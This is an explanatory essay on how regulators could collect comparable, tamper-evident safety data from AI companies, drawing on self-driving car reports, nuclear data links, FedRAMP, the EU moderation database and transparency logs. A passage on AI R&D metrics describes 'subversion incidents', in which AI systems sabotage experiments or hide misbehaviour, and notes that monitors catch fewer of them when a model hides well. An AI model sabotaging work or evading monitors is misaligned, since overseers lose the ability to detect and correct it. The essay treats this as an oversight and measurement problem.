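Since 2014, California has required companies testing autonomous vehicles to report their annual test mileage and their disengagements, which are occasions when a safety driver took control because of a technical failure or some other concern. Test cars covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Because the reports include both the events (disengagements) and the exposure (miles driven), anyone can calculate miles per disengagement and rank the companies, although the department warns that it did not design the reports for comparing them.

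Such a ranking would be misleading because disengagements depend on the safety driver and the roads as well as the car. A cautious driver who takes over early adds a disengagement, and a company that tests on quiet roads will have fewer. A company could also improve its figure by telling drivers to intervene later. The reports leave out private roads, other states, simulations and any driving under a deployment permit, so a company's most mature service may not appear in them.

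Even companies that did well on this measure disliked it. Cruise's miles per disengagement rose by 134% in 2019, but its co-founder Kyle Vogt called it "a myth" that disengagements meaningfully signal readiness for commercial use (Claims Journal, *California Releases Autonomous Mileage Reports Car Makers Love to Hate*, 2020). Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, also rejected the metric.

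California has dropped disengagement reporting. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included precautionary and routine takeovers. The rules that replaced it in April 2026 cover system failures, vehicles that get stuck, hard braking and miles travelled, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

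Some of these new metrics are defined more precisely than others. A takeover now counts only if the driver was responding to a malfunction that kept the system from reliably doing its share of the driving. The industry had asked for this change, and someone at the company presumably decides which takeovers qualify. Hard braking leaves much less to judgement. Under the department's February proposal, an event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second, with a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a public road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Two programs reading the same sensor data should get the same count. The count still isn't a measure of safety, because a car should brake hard for a child in the road.

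The other data set is national. Since 2021, the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required named companies to report crashes in which an automated system was engaged within the 30 seconds before the crash. Companies have five days to report serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital, set off an air bag or hit a pedestrian or cyclist. They have until the middle of the following month to report most lesser crashes involving self-driving cars.

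NHTSA defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A company's duty to report starts with an allegation, even if the company has not verified the facts. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to spare companies from making subjective decisions about what to report. The agency also kept the 30-second rule, partly because changing it could make new reports hard to compare with old ones.

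But the order doesn't require companies to report mileage. NHTSA declined to add that requirement this year, saying the order is meant to give early warning of possible defects and was not built for "apples-to-apples" scorecards. This makes sense for finding defects, because an engineer investigating why a car hit a cyclist doesn't need to know the fleet's total mileage. Without mileage, though, the crash counts can't be used to rank companies, since the company with the most crashes may simply have the most cars.

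Even the number of crashes is hard to interpret. Under earlier versions of the order, a manufacturer, a software developer and an operator could all report the same collision, so NHTSA warned that the total number of reports "is not a meaningful safety metric". The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, told the agency that it had set aside 25% of the unique records it examined because the incident was not on a public road, involved a car under manual control or was not a crash (IIHS, 2026). Of the remaining crashes, 78% were too minor to compare with what human drivers report to the police, which left about one record in six for that comparison.

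### What the miles added

Waymo studied 7.14 million miles that its cars drove with no one at the wheel and compared their crashes with benchmarks for human drivers. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) use this study in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* to explain what the public databases lack. Because Waymo knew its own mileage, it could calculate a crash rate and ask whether people driving the same distance would have crashed more often. It could not have made this comparison from the federal crash reports alone.

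Adding miles raised the question of which human drivers to compare the cars with, since motorways and city streets have very different crash rates. Waymo's later study, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), matched its benchmarks to the company's vehicle types, road types and locations. The company found that, over 56.7 million miles, its cars had 79% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

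IIHS has since reached a similar result independently. Over nearly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same places and years, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement*. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the Waymo rate is based on only 64 crashes. For a count of rare events, the 95% margin is roughly twice the square root of the count, here 16 crashes. The true rate could therefore plausibly be from about 1.0 to 1.6 per million miles, still far below the human rate.

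This is good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do. It can't show whether they crash less often than a competitor's, because companies don't have to report their mileage. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, only Waymo volunteers it. The independent study also depends on a denominator that Waymo supplied.

The average combines cities with very different results. Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, only 35% below it in San Francisco, and slightly above it in Austin, where the sample was small, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Differences like these can reverse a ranking of companies by average crash rate. For example, if one company has 1 crash per million miles in an easy city and 3 in a hard one, and a rival has 0.9 and 2.7, the rival's crash rate is 10% lower in both.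 But if each drives 10 million miles, the first company 9 million of them in the easy city and the rival 9 million in the hard one, the first has 12 crashes and the rival about 25.

Deaths are even harder to measure because they are so rare. Americans die on the roads at a rate of roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that it was doing better. A fleet with no deaths in 7.14 million miles could not rule out a death rate 35 times the national average. AI companies can measure common failures more easily, since a popular chatbot handles an enormous number of requests, but they will have the same difficulty with rare, catastrophic ones.

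### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues conclude from these cases that data can be accurate and useful for monitoring and still not support a comparison. They propose an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the assumptions that connect a measurement to a claim. The evaluator starts with the claim and works out what data it would need, instead of starting with whatever the logs contain. A contract for the weekly refusal share would look something like this:

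| What the contract must settle | Why driving data fell short | For the weekly refusal share |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the event represents the ability in question | Disengagements partly measure how cautious safety drivers are | Whether refusing more requests makes the model safer or only less helpful |
| The exposure | Federal crash reports have no mileage | All harmful requests, including an estimate of those the classifier missed |
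| The conditions to which the claim applies | Phoenix and San Francisco give different results | Languages, products, customers and safeguards |
| How events enter the data | Companies learn about crashes in different ways | Which software detects requests and refusals, and how often it errs |
| Who has access and who chooses the comparison | Waymo supplies its own mileage | Which outsiders can see the records, and who picks the rival models |

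A metric can be useful for tracking one company over time even if it can't be used to compare companies. If a company's refusal share falls from 95% to 80% in a week while the metric's definition and the company's mix of users stay the same, something has probably gone wrong, and a regulator can ask about it without knowing anything about other companies. To say that the company's model is less safe than a competitor's, the regulator would need every row of the table to match for both companies.

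Lin and colleagues also recommend planning the measurement before a system goes into use, because nobody can recover exposure data that the company never logged. They would let companies evaluate themselves, since companies often have the only complete data, but want them to disclose their methods and let outsiders replicate the results where possible.

The contract is a sensible checklist, but it is only a concept so far. It doesn't specify how closely two companies' conditions must match for a comparison to be fair, and that is probably what a regulator and a company would argue about.

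### Three metrics for AI research

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for how far AI companies have automated their own research and whether people can still oversee it. Three of them, covering spending, defects and misbehaviour, are good test cases because their definitions range from an exact formula to an open question.

The capital share of research spending has the exact formula:

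capital share = computing costs for research and development ÷ all research and development spending × 100

Companies already track these costs for budgets and taxes, and standard tax definitions could make their figures easier to compare. A regulator would still need a rule for pricing computing power. Suppose two companies use the same amount of computing power and each spend $400 million on everything else. One rents its chips for $600 million and reports a capital share of 60%. The other owns its chips, puts their cost for the year at $300 million, and reports 43%.

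With a common accounting rule, a regulator could fairly compare how the two companies spend their money, but could not conclude that the one with the higher share had automated more of its research. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the share can also rise because of bigger training runs, changes in chip prices or waste.

The defect rate is the proportion of AI-generated research outputs, such as code changes and analyses of experiments, that turn out to be flawed. It has a proper exposure, the number of outputs. Chan and colleagues suggest taking random samples and reporting results separately by severity and by how much oversight the work received. A defect is fairly easy to define for code, but reasonable people may disagree about what counts as one in a scientific paper, and the mistake may not come to light for years.

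The metric also needs a time limit, because people have had longer to find defects in last year's code than in last week's. Counting only defects found in, say, the first 90 days would fix that. A larger problem is that a company that checks its work carefully finds more defects, and a time limit would not change this. "Human review" could mean a detailed audit at one company and a quick glance at another. The defect rate can therefore track one company's code over time if its checks stay the same, but comparing companies would require a shared definition and equally thorough inspection.

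Subversion incidents are attempts by AI systems to undermine real research work, for example by sabotaging an experiment or hiding misbehaviour. A regulator would want this metric most of the three, but it is the least ready for comparison. The summary figure gives the number and severity of incidents without accounting for how much the systems were used. Subversion is also hard to tell from a misunderstood instruction, and the count is lower when a model hides its behaviour well.

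Suppose AI systems at one company make 100 such attempts and its monitors catch 90% of them, while systems at another company make 300 and its monitors catch 20%. The first company reports 90 incidents and the second reports 60, so the second looks better even though its systems made three times as many attempts.

Another of the 14 metrics could partly correct this. It measures how often a company's oversight catches an AI system that testers have told to misbehave. Dividing each company's incident count by its detection rate would recover the true figures of 100 and 300 if real subversion is about as easy to catch as staged subversion. That is a big assumption, since a model acting on its own might be subtler than one following a tester's instructions. A regulator would also need the number of tasks the agents carried out to turn the corrected count into a rate.

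Chan and colleagues nevertheless list both subversion incidents and the capital share as promising candidates for confidential reporting to governments, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals would protect companies' secrets. But if companies defined subversion differently, nobody could interpret the total number of incidents, and the government could no longer see which company's definition was causing the problem.

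## Sending the data to the regulator

Once a metric has a fixed definition, the company's computers must send it in a form the regulator's computers can check. Nuclear plants, cloud providers and social media platforms already give governments machine-readable data, in three different ways.

### A weekly record, step by step

This invented record reports one week's refusal share for one model on one channel:

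```
{
  "schema": "refusal-share/1.2",
  "report_id": "EX-2027-W06-API",
  "replaces": null,
  "sender": "example-ai",
  "model": "example-model-4.1",
  "channel": "api",
  "period_start": "2027-02-08T00:00:00Z",
  "period_end": "2027-02-15T00:00:00Z",
  "harmful_detected": 3000,
  "harmful_refused": 2850,
  "missed_estimate": 1000,
  "missed_refused_estimate": 400,
  "grader": "example-grader-2.0",
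  "quality": "good",
  "created_at": "2027-02-15T02:10:00Z"
}
```

The record contains counts, from which the regulator calculates the rates. The counts match the earlier example, in which the true refusal rate was 81% but the classifier's misses raised the reported rate to 95%. The company estimates those misses by having people re-read a random sample of traffic. In the quality field, the company reports whether it trusts its measurement that week.

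The first line names the schema that the rest must follow. For example, counts must be whole numbers and times must be in UTC. The regulator's software validates each record against the schema, then checks whether the numbers are plausible. It should reject a record with more refusals than requests, and flag a record for human review if harmful requests have fallen by 90% since the previous week. These checks can't detect a grader that misclassified half the replies, because the resulting numbers would look normal.

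The company's server proves its identity by signing the record with a secret cryptographic key, and the regulator checks the signature against the matching public key, which the company registered earlier. A valid signature shows that somebody with the secret key sent the record. The record already includes the measurement period and the time it was created, and the regulator adds the arrival time so that it can identify late reports.

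The server then sends the record to the regulator over an encrypted connection. If the connection fails, the server keeps the record and tries again. This can deliver the same record twice, so the regulator uses the report ID to discard the second copy. The regulator also sends back a receipt with an acceptance or a list of errors. If nothing has arrived by the deadline, the dashboard should show a gap, since a zero or a copy of last week's figure would hide the failure.

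To correct a mistake in a record, the company sends a new record with the old record's ID in the "replaces" field, and the regulator keeps both.

Versioning deals with changes in a metric's definition or in the instruments used to measure it. Suppose the company installs a better classifier that detects 600 of the 1,000 harmful requests the old one missed, and the model had refused 40% of those 600. The reported share of harmful requests refused falls from 95% to about 86%, although the model hasn't changed. If the company runs both classifiers for a few weeks and reports both results, the regulator can see how much of the drop comes from the new classifier.

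### The nuclear data link

The oldest direct model for such a feed is the Emergency Response Data System (ERDS), which links the computers at US nuclear power plants to the operations centre of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It grew out of the March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when the regulator depended on a voice-only link for plant data. According to the NRC's guide for plant operators, *Emergency Response Data System*, relaying and checking readings by voice took too long and produced too many errors, and wrong readings led experts to investigate problems that didn't exist.

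The replacement took more than a decade. NRC's *Emergency Response Data System (Generic Letter 89-15)* (1989) invited plants to join voluntarily, at an estimated cost of $20,000 to $50,000 per reactor if they needed no new hardware. The agency had tried the idea with three plants and found that its staff stopped asking for individual readings and instead asked about the plant's overall condition and the operators' plans. The letter gives no error counts, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. The NRC installed the system in 1991 and 1992 and later required it at every operating plant.

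Each reactor has its own data stream. The stream covers the reactor core and its cooling system, conditions inside the containment building, releases of radioactivity, and the weather, which affects where a release would go. The plant sends a new packet every 15 seconds. A packet starts with a site code and the time, then gives an identifier, a value and a quality tag for each measurement. The tag shows whether the value is good, suspect, bad, or typed in by an operator.

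The packet ends with a checksum, a number calculated from the contents so that the receiver can detect damage in transit. The ERDS checksum adds up the bytes, so it would not detect two swapped digits. Protection against deliberate tampering has to come from the encrypted connection, which runs through a device that the NRC owns and manages at the plant's end.

The best idea in ERDS for AI reporting is probably its Data Point Library, which explains what each measurement means at each plant. One sample entry describes a water tank whose level the plant reports as a percentage. Each 1% is 1,692 gallons, but at 0% the tank still holds 245,000 gallons, because the gauge covers only the part the plant normally uses. Without this note, a regulator who saw "0%" during an emergency would think the tank was empty. AI metrics need similar notes, since a refusal share of 0% could mean a safeguard had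 failed or a different model had handled all the harmful requests.

Plants must tell the NRC at least 30 days before they change hardware or software in a way that could affect the transmission. They have until 30 days after a change to the library to report it, so the NRC could be reading a gauge with an outdated description for up to a month. AI companies change their systems far more often than plants do, so this could happen more often with them.

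The plant must activate ERDS within an hour of declaring an Alert, the second-lowest of four emergency levels, or anything more serious. The NRC cannot start the link itself. Plants don't have to send data from before the link began, so the first hour of an accident could be missing from the feed. If the operators fail to recognise the emergency, they won't activate the link. The AI incident laws have the same weakness. The NRC now encourages plants to transmit all the time, which would fix both problems.

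The agency tests the link with every operating plant each quarter. Plants can send drill data to a separate server so that nobody mistakes an exercise for an accident. The agency has also kept the telephone line, because instrument readings don't show what the operators are planning to do.

### FedRAMP 20x and evidence that stays with the company

Nuclear plants push their data to the regulator. FedRAMP, the US government programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies, mostly uses a pull system. Under its *Certification Data Sharing* (2026), a provider keeps its security evidence in an online store called a trust center, and agencies' software fetches it without asking permission each time. A provider that denies an agency access must tell FedRAMP within five business days.

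In a pull system, a company could change the evidence between the regulator's visits. FedRAMP therefore requires providers to create a snapshot to match each quarterly report and keep it available for as long as they hold the certification. Providers in all but the lowest of its four certification classes (A to D) must also publish at least 30 days of availability data through a service that keeps working when the main product goes down.

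FedRAMP 20x, the newer route to certification, asks providers to show through continuous measurement that their protections work. These measurements are called Key Security Indicators, and one of them concerns restrictions on network traffic. FedRAMP's certification rules (2026) require at least two automated checks of each indicator and six months of past results for Class C services, and at least four checks and 18 months of results for Class D. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires 20x providers to check their machines every seven days in Class B and every three days in Class C, and to treat a failure in the checking process as a vulnerability. These requirements start on December 7, 2026, with a grace period until March. AI regulators should copy the rule on checking failures, because a company whose harmful-request classifier has crashed will otherwise report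 no harmful requests.

FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) also requires providers to send agencies a report every three months. The schema FedRAMP (2026) published for this report requires a section on reportable incidents, and the section's description asks for either the incidents or an attestation that none occurred. But the schema has no field for the attestation and requires nothing inside the section, so a report passes validation even if the section is empty. Software could not tell whether the quarter had no incidents or nobody filled in the section. FedRAMP deliberately keeps its schemas minimal so that providers can improve on them, but a required yes-or-no field on whether incidents occurred would take providers almost no effort to fill in.

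Some evidence suggests that the machine-readable approach works in practice. FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions in a pilot that ran from November 2025 to March 2026, and found that consistent schema files and clear criteria for failing a check significantly sped up its reviews. It did not publish review times, and the participants were not a random sample, since many had already passed an earlier pilot.

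FedRAMP 20x is also a poor model for comparing companies. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* explains that the programme mostly doesn't mandate specific numbers and lets providers choose measurements that suit their business. This makes sense for an agency deciding whether to trust one cloud service, but an AI regulator that did the same would receive metrics it could not compare, even if the files were well formatted.

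### What went wrong in the EU's moderation database

The EU has tried a push system. Its Digital Services Act requires online platforms to give a statement of reasons whenever they remove content, reduce its visibility or otherwise restrict it. Since September 2023, large platforms have sent these statements to the public DSA Transparency Database, mostly through an interface that lets their computers submit them directly. The eight largest social media platforms sent 630 million statements in the second half of 2025, or about 40 every second.

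*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353 million records that these platforms submitted in the first 100 days and found serious problems. The platforms left out most of the optional details, and a considerable share of the data was inconsistent, with X's the worst. For example, X, Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of fully automated moderation in their own transparency reports, but their database entries described the decisions as not fully automated. Some of the problems arose because the database's structure didn't suit everything the platforms needed to report.

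In July 2025 the European Commission introduced common templates for the transparency reports and adjusted the database to match, so researchers could compare the two with software for the first time. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that all eight platforms it studied still had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. Some used different procedures for the reports and the database, and so sent the Commission contradictory information. Facebook and Instagram submitted no records for two days at the end of July and sent the missing ones on August 1, so anyone who counted the records before then could have wrongly concluded that both platforms had stopped moderating.

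In the new reports, YouTube also reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. A simple plausibility check should have caught this, because adding every active business and an average month's foreign tourists to the population gives only 28.5 million. Google partly blamed privacy protections that limit its ability to recognise one person on several devices, but Trujillo and colleagues point out that the figures were for signed-in users.

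*When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), a study of moderation during an election, reached a similar conclusion about the database. It found no substantial improvement in the quality of the reports, and noted that platforms can technically comply while using vague categories and leaving optional fields blank. This is a strong argument for making every field needed to interpret a metric compulsory in AI reporting. The regulator should also automatically compare a company's feed with its other reports as they arrive, so that it doesn't have to wait for academics to find contradictions.

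### Choosing between push and pull, and how often to report

In a push system, the regulator has its own copy of the data and can easily spot a missing report. But it receives only what the company sends, and it has to store and protect everything. In a pull system, the company stores and protects more of the data, and the regulator can ask for details when it needs them, such as last Tuesday's refusals in Portuguese. However, the company sees every request and so learns what the regulator is investigating. A sensible reporting system for AI would probably use both, with companies pushing a few fixed metrics every week and keeping the detailed records ready for queries.

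The frequency of reporting determines which failures are visible. Take the safeguard from earlier that refuses 97% of harmful requests but fails completely for three hours one night. If requests arrive evenly, the failure looks like this:

| Reporting interval | Refusal share in the affected report |
|---|---|
| Hourly | 0% in three consecutive reports |
| Daily | About 85% |
| Weekly | About 95% |
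| Quarterly | About 96.9% |

A quarterly report almost completely hides the failure. Hourly reports contain so few events that chance alone can look like a failure. A service that detects 3,000 harmful requests a week detects about 18 an hour. If it refuses 97% of them overall, its hourly refusal rate would still fall below 90% by chance in about 17 hours of an ordinary week, and a regulator that investigated every one of these drops would soon stop investigating them.

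Event-triggered reports avoid most of this noise, but someone has to notice the event and decide that it must be reported. The reporting deadline also matters. FedRAMP used to require cloud providers to report every security incident within an hour. Its 2026 rules instead set deadlines based on the service's class and a severity rating from N1 to N5, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

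These schedules work best together. Daily or weekly reports suit refusal shares and availability, while quarterly reports are frequent enough to explain changes in definitions and give the grader's error rate. For emergencies, an AI regulator could copy ERDS and have companies maintain a live link that they test every quarter. The link might carry the number of running agents, their connections to outside systems and the status of each safeguard. It would be useful only if the regulator had staff on duty at all hours to monitor it.

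### A common format for AI risk

*Position* (Wasi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for an AI schema. It argues that governments need shared technical formats as well as laws, and proposes an "AI risk manifest", a machine-readable file that accompanies an AI system like a nutrition label on food. The file identifies the system and its version, and describes its intended use, training data, test results, fairness, energy use and monitoring. Each government could read the same file and apply its own legal limits.

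Wasi and colleagues give a full example for an invented system that helps recruiters sort résumés. The example includes a fingerprint of the exact model, a test set of 50,000 cases and a limit for each fairness measure. It also has a digital signature, though they acknowledge that the signature doesn't prove the values are true. They want independent auditors to rerun the tests, and suggest that companies let outsiders spot-check their telemetry.

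The example reports a "prompt injection pass rate" of 0.93, where prompt injection means hiding instructions for a model in the text it reads. Presumably the model resisted 93% of the attacks, but a reader could just as easily conclude that 93% of them succeeded. The monitoring section names three metrics to track after release, including the incident rate, but gives no values for them. The manifest describes the product well, but a regulator would need a separate feed, like the weekly record above, to see how the product is behaving.

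Wasi and colleagues expect the format to spread more through purchasing than treaties. Large public buyers would demand manifests within one or two years, cloud companies would settle on a common schema within about three, and a formal international standard might follow in four or five. They cite as precedent the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components that became a standard requirement after the US government began demanding it from suppliers. This route is plausible for companies that sell to governments, but it gives a regulator no power over those that don't.

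OpenTelemetry could supply much of the data for the feed. Its conventions for generative AI include standard names for the model a customer requested, the model that answered, the temperature, the cap on reply length and the reason the reply ended. Recording the temperature and length cap would supply two details that published results often omit, and recording both models would show when a fallback model answered, as can happen with Claude Fable 5. OpenTelemetry's collector, a program that gathers telemetry, can remove sensitive fields and forward the rest to several destinations, which could include a regulator.

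OpenTelemetry mainly standardises how companies record what happened in the software. Each company's grader still has to judge whether a request was harmful or a reply dangerous, and two companies' graders may disagree even when they record their judgements under the same field name.

### Keeping the data confidential

Even a small feed raises confidentiality problems. Logs may contain users' medical questions or business plans. Detailed metrics can reveal trade secrets, such as how many customers use a product, and can help attackers. If a company reports that its model refuses 97% of harmful requests in English and 40% in Portuguese, an attacker who sees the report will know to try Portuguese.

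If the regulator stores all the data centrally, a single breach could expose every company's weak points at once. FedRAMP's trust centers avoid this by leaving the evidence with each provider. FedRAMP also tells providers to plan for a leak and to omit details that would help an attacker, but not to hide real risks. In its example, a provider may write that backup credentials are in a fire-rated safe in a secure location, but should not mention the safe's model or that it is in the chief executive's office. ERDS limits the damage by letting state officials see data only from their own emergency zones.

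Data could also become public through public-records requests. The US Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies, but it exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. California's SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk from the state's public-records law. Data that stays in a company's store may fall outside these laws, since the federal act covers records that an agency has obtained and controls. That would protect companies, but it would also prevent journalists and researchers from requesting the evidence.

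The simplest protection is aggregation, which means reporting totals instead of individual events, as the weekly record above does. But suppose that 100 of its 3,000 detected requests were in Portuguese and the model refused 40 of them. It refused 2,810 of the other 2,900, so the total is still 95%, and the regulator can't see that the safeguard fails on most Portuguese requests. Breaking the figures down by language would solve this, but if the regulator protected privacy by hiding every group with fewer than, say, ten requests, it wouldn't see the figures for the rarest languages.

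De-identification keeps individual records but removes the details that link them to a person or company. US airlines do this with data their aircraft record on routine flights. They remove details such as the flight number, date and crew, and many share the results through a Federal Aviation Administration programme, whose analysts look for hazards across the industry. The analysts might find that pilots often approach a certain runway too fast, but they can't tell from the shared data which airline has the worst record. The programme is therefore useful for learning about common hazards but not for enforcing a target against one company.

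Anonymizing the data would work less well for AI companies than for airlines. Dozens of airlines fly similar aircraft, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so a record showing a billion requests a week would identify its sender by size alone. Users are also hard to anonymize, because the text of a conversation may reveal who wrote it even after the company has removed the name. The EU's moderation database avoids that risk by holding no personal data and no direct links to posts, but this means nobody can use it to check whether a platform was right to remove a particular post.

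Differential privacy protects people by adding random noise to published figures. The noise is large enough that the result would look much the same whether or not any one person was in the data. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the protection, and a smaller ε means more noise. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero, whose width is:

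noise scale = the most that one person can change the count ÷ ε

Suppose the regulator wants to publish how many Portuguese requests the model failed to refuse, and there were 60, each from a different user. One person can change the count by one, so with ε = 0.5 the noise has a scale of 2, and 95% of the time it shifts the count by no more than about 6. The published figure would usually be between 54 and 66, which is still useful. One person's presence makes any result at most about 1.65 times as likely, since e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. For a language with only two failures, though, the same noise would usually give a figure between −4 and 8, so differential privacy hides the rare events that a safety regulator may care about most.

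If one user could account for ten of the requests, the noise would have to be ten times as large, which would hide more detail. Weekly publication also weakens the protection, because the values of ε add up. For a user who appears every week, 52 reports at an ε of 0.5 give a total of 26, which is practically no guarantee. Keeping the year's total at 0.5 by dividing it equally among the reports would mean adding noise of up to about 312 in either direction to each week's count of 60.

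Companies should send the regulator exact counts, and the regulator should add the noise for differential privacy to the figures it publishes. A company that added its own noise could keep generating it until it got a flattering number, and an inspector could no longer match the report to the logs. Differential privacy does little to protect companies' secrets. Hiding whether one of five companies was included in an industry total would require noise about as large as that company's whole contribution, and the public would learn almost nothing from the total.

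## Records that reveal later changes

An inspector can compare a company's reports with its logs, but this proves little if the company can edit the logs first. Cryptography lets anyone who kept a short hash of the original logs detect such edits, although it can't prevent them.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, calculated with a public formula. SHA-256, a widely used formula, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and a tiny change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same SHA-256 hash as the first. A regulator who holds the hash of last Tuesday's log can therefore check whether a log the company hands over later is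 the same one, without having had a copy.

A digital signature, like the one on the weekly record, shows who wrote a file, which a hash can't do because anyone can calculate one. The company's software makes the signature from the record's hash and the secret key, so it fits only that exact record. The signature therefore reveals changes made by anyone else, but not changes made by the company, which can sign a new version as easily as it signed the old one.

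### Four days in a hash chain

In a hash chain, each record contains the hash of the one before it. Suppose a company writes a daily safety report in this way (the hashes are invented and shortened to four characters):

| Day | Harmful requests refused | Previous report's hash | This report's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 415 of 430 | none | 7c1e |
| Tuesday | 310 of 428 | 7c1e | a93b |
| Wednesday | 409 of 425 | a93b | 52d0 |
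| Thursday | 418 of 433 | 52d0 | e86f |

Tuesday's figure was poor, so on Friday a manager changes it from 310 to 410. The hash of Tuesday's report is now 1b77, but Wednesday's report still contains a93b, so the check between Tuesday and Wednesday fails. The manager can put 1b77 into Wednesday's report, but that changes Wednesday's hash and breaks the link to Thursday. If the manager updates Thursday's report too, every link works again, but the chain now ends in 30c4 instead of e86f.

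A company with the only copy could do all this in a fraction of a second and sign every report again. Nothing in the new chain would show that an old one had existed. Sending e86f to the regulator on Thursday evening solves this problem. That one value commits the company to all four reports, because each hash depends on everything before it.

The company could instead have an outside timestamping service sign the hash along with the time. The signature proves that the report existed by that time, but a company could get timestamps for two versions of Tuesday's report and later show the one it prefers. A deposit with the regulator prevents this because the regulator would see both.

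The company can still rewrite anything it has written since its last deposit, so deposits should be frequent. Hourly deposits total only 768 bytes a day.

A deposited hash reveals almost nothing about a long log, but it can make it possible to guess the contents of a short report. If an outsider knew everything in a report except how many of 3,000 harmful requests the model refused, they could hash all 3,001 possible versions and see which one matched. Adding a long random number to the report before hashing it prevents this.

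The company also has to keep the reports, because nobody can reconstruct a report from its hash. In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, Valsorda warns that losing an original looks the same as refusing to show it. A regulator should probably treat the two alike, because otherwise a company could hide a report by claiming to have lost it.

### Hash trees and transparency logs

Long chains are awkward to check. To confirm that an early record belongs to a chain of a million, an inspector may have to work through every record after it.

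A hash tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs. The software hashes each of the four reports above, then hashes Monday's and Tuesday's hashes together, and does the same for Wednesday's and Thursday's. Finally, it hashes those two results together to get a single value, called the root. To prove that Tuesday's report is in the tree, the company supplies the report, Monday's hash, and the combined hash for Wednesday and Thursday. The inspector repeats the calculation and checks that it gives the same root.

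This inclusion proof takes two hashes for four reports, and each doubling of the number of reports adds only one more. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, proving one entry among a million takes about 20 hashes:

20 hashes × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

A transparency log is a list built on such a tree. The operator can add entries but can't delete or edit them without detection. The operator regularly publishes a checkpoint, a signed statement of the log's size and root.

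A consistency proof shows that the log has only grown between two checkpoints. Suppose the log had four entries last week and has eight now. The operator supplies one hash that covers the four new entries, and the inspector combines it with last week's root. The result should match the new root, but it won't if someone has changed any of the first four entries since last week. Other log sizes may need a few more hashes, but the proof stays short even for huge logs.

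Records that reveal later changes are no longer difficult to build. Valsorda used free tools to add a transparency log to a small web service in under 500 lines of code.

### Catching an operator with two logs

A dishonest operator could keep two logs, one for the regulator with 310 refusals on Tuesday and one for the public with 410. Each would pass every check above. If the regulator and the public compared checkpoints, they would find two different roots for the same log size, both signed by the operator. That would be very strong evidence of deception, but it is difficult to ensure that somebody makes the comparison.

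According to Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?*, a witness automatically checks that a log is consistent with every checkpoint the witness has already signed, and signs a new checkpoint only if it is. Users then reject any checkpoint without enough witness signatures. If there are 15 witnesses and users require eight signatures, two conflicting versions of the log would need 16 signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both. If users require ten, at least five witnesses would have to sign both.

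A network of 15 such devices already exists, with custodians in different places, but one team operates it, so the devices are less independent than 15 separately run ones would be. The software that counts signatures can also be flawed. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-49834* (2026) describes a flaw in a tool for verifying signed software. The flaw, since fixed, let a single compromised log satisfy a rule requiring several logs.

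Witnesses never need to read the entries, so foreign regulators, universities or even rival AI companies could witness a log of confidential safety data without learning any company's refusal share. But they would also sign a log of false or meaningless entries if it was consistent.

### What website certificates have taught

The best evidence on transparency logs comes from websites. A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, a signed file from a company called a certificate authority. In 2011, attackers breached the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued at least 531 fraudulent certificates. Someone used a fraudulent google.com certificate to intercept the connections of people in Iran. DigiNotar had known about the breach for more than a month, according to *Certificate Transparency*, an article in Communications of the ACM.

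Under Certificate Transparency, the system that followed, authorities put the certificates they issue into public logs. Many browsers now reject a certificate unless it comes with receipts from at least two logs. Website owners can search the logs for certificates they never asked for.

*Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) describes how Google checked certificate logs in September 2015 and found an unauthorised certificate for google.com, issued by a Symantec brand. Symantec investigated and reported 23 improper test certificates. Google's engineers then found more in a few minutes, using only the logs. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that a second Symantec audit found another 164 certificates across 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. Symantec's first report had therefore covered less than 1%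 of the total.

Google complained that Symantec couldn't work out the size of its own problem even after an audit. That is a strong argument for giving outsiders a log to search, even if Symantec didn't lie. An AI company might well be just as unable to say how often its safeguards failed last year.

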